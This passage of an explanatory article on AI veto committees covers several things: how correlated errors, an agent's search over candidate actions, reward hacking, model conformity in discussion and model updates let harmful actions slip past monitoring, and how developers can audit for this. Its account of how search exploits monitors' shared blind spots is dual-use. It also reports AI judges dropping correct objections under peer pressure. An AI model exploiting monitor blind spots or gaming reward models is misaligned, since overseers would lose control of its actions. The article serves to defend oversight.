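|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger but similar | 150 | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| Weaker but different | 400 | 110 | 50 | 45 |

The weaker candidate catches almost twice as many of the harmful actions that the committee now misses as the stronger candidate does, but it also blocks nearly four times as many additional acceptable actions. If one action in 100 is harmful, adding the stronger candidate is worthwhile once permitting a harmful action is about 20 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. The weaker candidate becomes the better choice when permitting a harmful action is more than about 65 times as bad. If one action in ten is harmful, that threshold falls to about 6 times.

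The developer can also adjust the thresholds after a member joins, so that over-blocking stays the same. In the suspicion-score model, one member with a 5% false-veto rate misses 36.1% of harmful actions. Adding an equally good member whose scores correlate at 0.8 with the first member's reduces the miss rate only to 33.8%.

Suppose the second member is independent but weaker, with harmful actions scoring only 1.5 standard deviations higher than acceptable ones. Alone, with a 5% false-veto rate, it would miss 56% of harmful actions. Yet if the two members have equal false-veto rates, together they miss 32.5%, less than the pair of similar stronger members. The weaker member is the better addition only because the stronger candidate is so similar to the first member. If the stronger candidate's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the first member's, that pair would miss 30.1%.

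A developer can estimate h most efficiently by showing candidates the harmful actions that the current committee missed. A good committee misses few, so the estimate will often be rough. If the developer tests many candidates on the same 20 missed actions and picks the best, some of that candidate's apparent advantage will be luck. Testing it on a second set of missed actions will give a fairer estimate.

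## How the estimate fails once the committee is in use

A developer who has measured B_n and M_n on a test set can rely on them only while the committee reviews actions like those in the test and its members vote as they did then. In use, however, an agent may search for actions that get past the committee, members may see each other's votes, and either the actions or the members may change.

### Searching among permitted actions

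Suppose an agent generates many candidate actions, drops any that a committee member vetoes, and carries out the highest-scoring one left. The score might be expected profit or the share of a task that the action completes.

Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful, every member misses them, and they score higher than any acceptable candidate. An agent that generates K candidates will carry out a harmful one whenever at least one of the K is harmful, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^K.

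| Candidates | Chance that the agent carries out a harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The committee is the same in every row. Adding members who share the blind spot wouldn't change any of these figures, because those members would veto only lower-scoring candidates.

An agent that searches through many candidates can also exploit errors that members share only partly. Suppose 10% of candidates are harmful, harmful candidates always score highest, and ten members each miss 20% of the harmful ones. If the agent generates 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one harmful candidate gets past all ten members is about 1 in 100,000 when errors are independent. The chance is 17% in the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.2.

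Search makes harm more likely when the same feature gives a harmful plan a high score and keeps members from vetoing it, as when a fraudulent plan looks both profitable and normal. If harmful and acceptable candidates scored alike, search would make little difference. A developer can check for this problem by auditing a sample of the actions the agent carried out and a random sample of the candidates the committee permitted. If harm is more common in the first sample, the search is selecting harmful actions that the committee missed. The gap should widen as the agent generates more candidates.

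### Reward models that use the lowest score

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reward models, which predict how much people will like a language model's response. Developers use the predicted scores to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model further. Both methods can favor responses that score well only because of the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. One defense is to score each response with several reward models and keep the lowest score. A response then passes a threshold only if every model's score does, so one low score is enough to reject it.

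Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with groups of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. A larger reward model stood in for human judgment, labeling the training examples and grading the results. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They used each group's scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. True quality did not fall as the search grew when they used the lowest of the five scores, but it did fall when they used the average and the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the groups of five improved final quality by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Training the language model against the lowest score reduced reward hacking, but stopping it also required a small penalty for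 drifting from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The pretraining seed also determined which sample of text a model was trained on. They compared groups of five reward models that had different pretraining seeds to groups of five that shared a seed. The table shows how often a summary picked by the largest reward models beat one from the original language model, as judged by a still larger reward model.

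| Scored by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Both groups used average scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score worked worse overall, though slightly better than the average for summaries scored by smaller reward models. Reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the same responses, so changing only the fine-tuning seed helped less.

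Pretraining the reward models separately didn't remove every shared error. In one set of human preference data, about 8% of the answers were lists, but after a language model was trained against five such reward models, roughly half of its answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although a model trained to be factually accurate learned to write short ones with fewer numbers. All five reward models favored these changes, so using the lowest of their scores would have given little protection.

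Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can use the members' scores alone to find errors that all the members share. Disagreement between members reveals only the errors they don't share. If every member scores a response two points too high, their scores are the same as they would be if the response were two points better and they had made no error.

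They also limit how much search can exploit the members' average score. If errors have thin tails, as in a bell curve, and any constant bias is set aside, the average overrates the chosen response by at most

√(2v ln K)

on average, where K is the number of candidates and v measures the spread of the error in the average score. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of 1.7. Adding members reduces v, but shared errors limit the reduction, as in the Kish formula.

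In a test on 120 math problems, Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 candidate answers to each problem. The candidates included a correct answer for 44 of the problems. Choosing by each answer's lowest score gave a correct answer to 13 of those 44, choosing by its average score gave 12, and using the best single judge gave 9. The differences between the rules were too small to distinguish from chance.

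Another approach is to penalize unfamiliar responses even when every member rates them highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that such a penalty can reduce reward hacking in a simplified model. This could help with the shared errors above, since Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all their reward models made the same extrapolation errors on responses very different from the training data.

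### When members see each other's votes

If members vote secretly and at the same time, every lone objection blocks the action. If they discuss the action first, a lone objector may give in and let it through. Members who join an existing objection don't change the outcome, because one veto already blocks the action.

Suppose five members each veto 5% of acceptable actions and miss 20% of harmful ones. Suppose also that when they discuss their votes, a lone objector gives in half the time, whether right or wrong, and nobody else changes their vote.

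| Errors | B_5, secret votes | B_5, after discussion | M_5, secret votes | M_5, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22.6% | 12.4% | 0.032% | 0.35% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.2 | 16.5% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

With discussion, the committee lets through eleven times as many harmful actions as it does without discussion when members' errors are independent, and nearly three times as many when they are correlated. Discussion would work better if lone objectors gave in mostly when they were mistaken.

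Experiments with language models show that correct members often give in, though the rate varies greatly. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that when three copies of one model disagreed at first and then debated, wrong copies persuaded a correct one to change its answer in 35–40% of cases. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8% for one model to 90% for another. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven supposed participants had all given. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first.

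One correct ally greatly reduces conformity in people, from about 32% to 5.5% in a classic experiment. An ally did not help the models when both the ally and the majority came from the model's own group, where conformity was 16.7% without an ally and 16.4% with one. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that a single dissenter could even make conformity worse. A second correct objector may therefore not keep the first from conforming.

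Discussion can also correct mistakes. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had teams of models solve logic puzzles about who was lying. Debate raised the share of four-player puzzles solved from 17% to 69%, and of eight-player puzzles from 3% to 36%. But agents that started in a wrong majority ended up right in only 3.6% of cases for the weakest model and 34.4% for the strongest. Agents can also check answers to these puzzles step by step, which they can't do for many judgments about harm. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), when a debating panel and a single model gave different verdicts, the panel was right in 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of cases on three datasets.

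Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested objections more directly by having six models judge whether content was safe, then judge it again after reading messages from six invented peers. These models joined an objection more often than they dropped one. When the peers called an item unsafe, models that would have called it safe switched 75.3% of the time. When the peers called an item safe, models that would have called it unsafe switched 16.8% of the time, a figure that includes both mistaken and correct objections.

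The models still dropped some correct objections when their peers wrongly called harmful items safe. The average model's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, a net loss of about 15% of its correct objections. A message from one supposed senior authority had much more varied effects, overturning 99.4% of one model's correct verdicts on harmful items but none of two other models' verdicts.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, distinguish between hiding a disagreement and losing it. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer with probability c. With probability a, an agent that does this also adopts the answer in private. Let γ be the net rate at which seeing dissent moves agents toward the right answer. Discussion can then rescue a team that starts out mostly wrong only if

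c < γ/(γ + a).

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, agents must hide fewer than 55% of their disagreements.

These probabilities also show when a secret vote helps a veto committee. Suppose members hide 40% of their disagreements and come to accept the majority's answer in half of those cases. A public vote then loses 40% of the dissenting votes, a secret vote after discussion loses 20%, and a secret vote before discussion loses none. These figures ignore members who speak up and later change their minds.

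In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, forcing agents to always state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them to always state their own answer helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. A secret vote after discussion would probably recover few objections from those three.

Instructions don't reliably fix this problem. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that promising agents a reward for correct answers didn't significantly reduce how often they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. When Hu and Qu told one model to think independently, it restored 44% of the verdicts it had changed.

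A safer design collects secret votes first and permits discussion only of the objections. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a rule under which a specific, checkable objection blocks a proposal until the objector withdraws it or acknowledges a written rebuttal. This stops the group from outvoting the objector, though it could still persuade the objector with a bad rebuttal. The developer can measure how often discussion makes lone objectors give in when they are right by comparing votes before and after discussion on actions known to be harmful.

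### New actions and updated members

Members may behave differently when conditions change, even if they vote separately. Similarly trained models can disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so new kinds of action may change both the individual error rates and the correlation. Hu and Qu's experiment shows that a small change in context can also change both. When the models judged alone, they wrongly flagged 36.4% of benign items on average, and a majority of the panel flagged 21.6%, compared with 8.6% if the errors had been independent. When they judged the items again after seeing six peers who offered no opinion, the average rate rose to 56.5%. The panel's rate rose to 43.0%, almost exactly the 43.9% expected from independent errors, so the sign of shared errors had disappeared.

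Changing the agent that proposes actions can have a similar effect. Ullah and Serwadda found that which committee protected best against mistakes depended on which model wrote the queries. A developer who replaces the proposing agent may therefore get a different M_n from the same committee.

A model update can change several members at once if they use the same underlying model. The developer may not know about the update. Mansuri and colleagues warn that a company hosting a model may later use the same name for a different version.

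An update can lower every member's miss rate and still make the committee miss more harmful actions. Suppose five members each miss 20% of harmful actions, with an error correlation of 0.2. An update cuts each member's miss rate to 10% but raises the correlation to 0.5. In the beta-binomial model, the chance that all five miss a harmful action, M_5, rises from 1.1% to 2.4%. If each member still vetoes 5% of acceptable actions, and the correlation between those errors also rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance that the committee blocks an acceptable action, B_5, falls from 16.5% to 11.0%. Running both versions on the same labelled actions would reveal the change.

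### What a falling veto rate can mean

A developer who watches only how often the committee blocks actions could mistake this update for good news. If a fraction p of proposals is harmful, the committee's veto rate is

(1 − p) × B_n + p × (1 − M_n).

The veto rate can fall because fewer proposals are harmful or because members now veto the same acceptable actions. The table compares the update with an improvement in the proposals, using the same beta-binomial model, with five members who each veto 5% of acceptable actions.

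| | Before | Better proposals | More similar members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are harmful | 10% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Each member's miss rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Error correlation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Veto rate | 24.7% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Blocked actions with only one objector | 40% | 53% | 22% |
| Harmful actions passed per 1,000 proposals | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The veto rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but the committee allows less than half as many harmful actions in one and more than twice as many in the other.

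The number of members who object to each proposal is more informative here. Harmful proposals usually draw several vetoes, so when they become rarer, a larger share of the remaining vetoes come from a single member. When members become more similar, they object together more often and this share falls. But it can also fall because members copy each other or because harmful proposals have become more obvious, so a change in the share is only a reason to investigate.

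### Checks while the committee is running

The developer again needs every member's vote to count lone and joint vetoes, but only for a random sample of actions. The counts also show what a different voting rule could achieve. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 cases in which a panel of three models gave a one-sided verdict on a claim although the evidence conflicted. In 13 of them, one model had flagged the conflict but was outvoted, so a single-veto rule could have stopped the error. In the other 14, all three models agreed on the one-sided verdict.

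A person can review lone vetoes to learn whether they are becoming less accurate, and records of the discussion may help. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) used such records to identify 39 of 175 cases in which an outvoted minority was right, but also made nine wrong reversals.

Lone vetoes can't reveal the harmful actions that nobody opposed. To estimate how often the committee misses such actions, a developer can insert known harmful actions into its work and cancel them before they take effect. In the example, 1,000 of these seeded cases would produce about 11 joint misses before the update and 24 after it, a noticeable difference, but 100 cases would produce only about 1 and 2. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, though a small set works only if those mistakes are common.

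Seeded cases cover only the kinds of harm that the developer has thought of. An agent's search may find others, so someone also needs to audit actions that no member opposed. In the table's three situations, 1,000 unopposed actions would contain about 1.5, 0.5 and 3 harmful ones. A random audit would need several thousand actions to distinguish the three situations reliably. It should sample actions the agent carried out, because those are the ones its search produced.

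A developer can add a second, targeted sample. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often judges miss the same corrupted factual claims, then checks high-risk acceptances against evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes another test, for medical questions on which every model agrees. The system searches for evidence against the agreed answer and asks the models again. Answers that change are good candidates for an audit, but answers that stay the same may still be wrong, because the models could all misread the new evidence in the same way.

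The auditor should not be another similar model. Afrin and Shihab also show that an auditor's own mistakes can look like errors shared by the whole committee. Two auditors can solve this if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the committee's. That may be hard to arrange, since the scores of two automated judges in the study correlated at 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

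After an update, the developer should repeat the original measurement on the old labelled actions, to see whether the members have changed, and on recent ones, to see whether the estimates still fit the committee's work. Updating one member at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a change and keeps a new blind spot from reaching every member at once.
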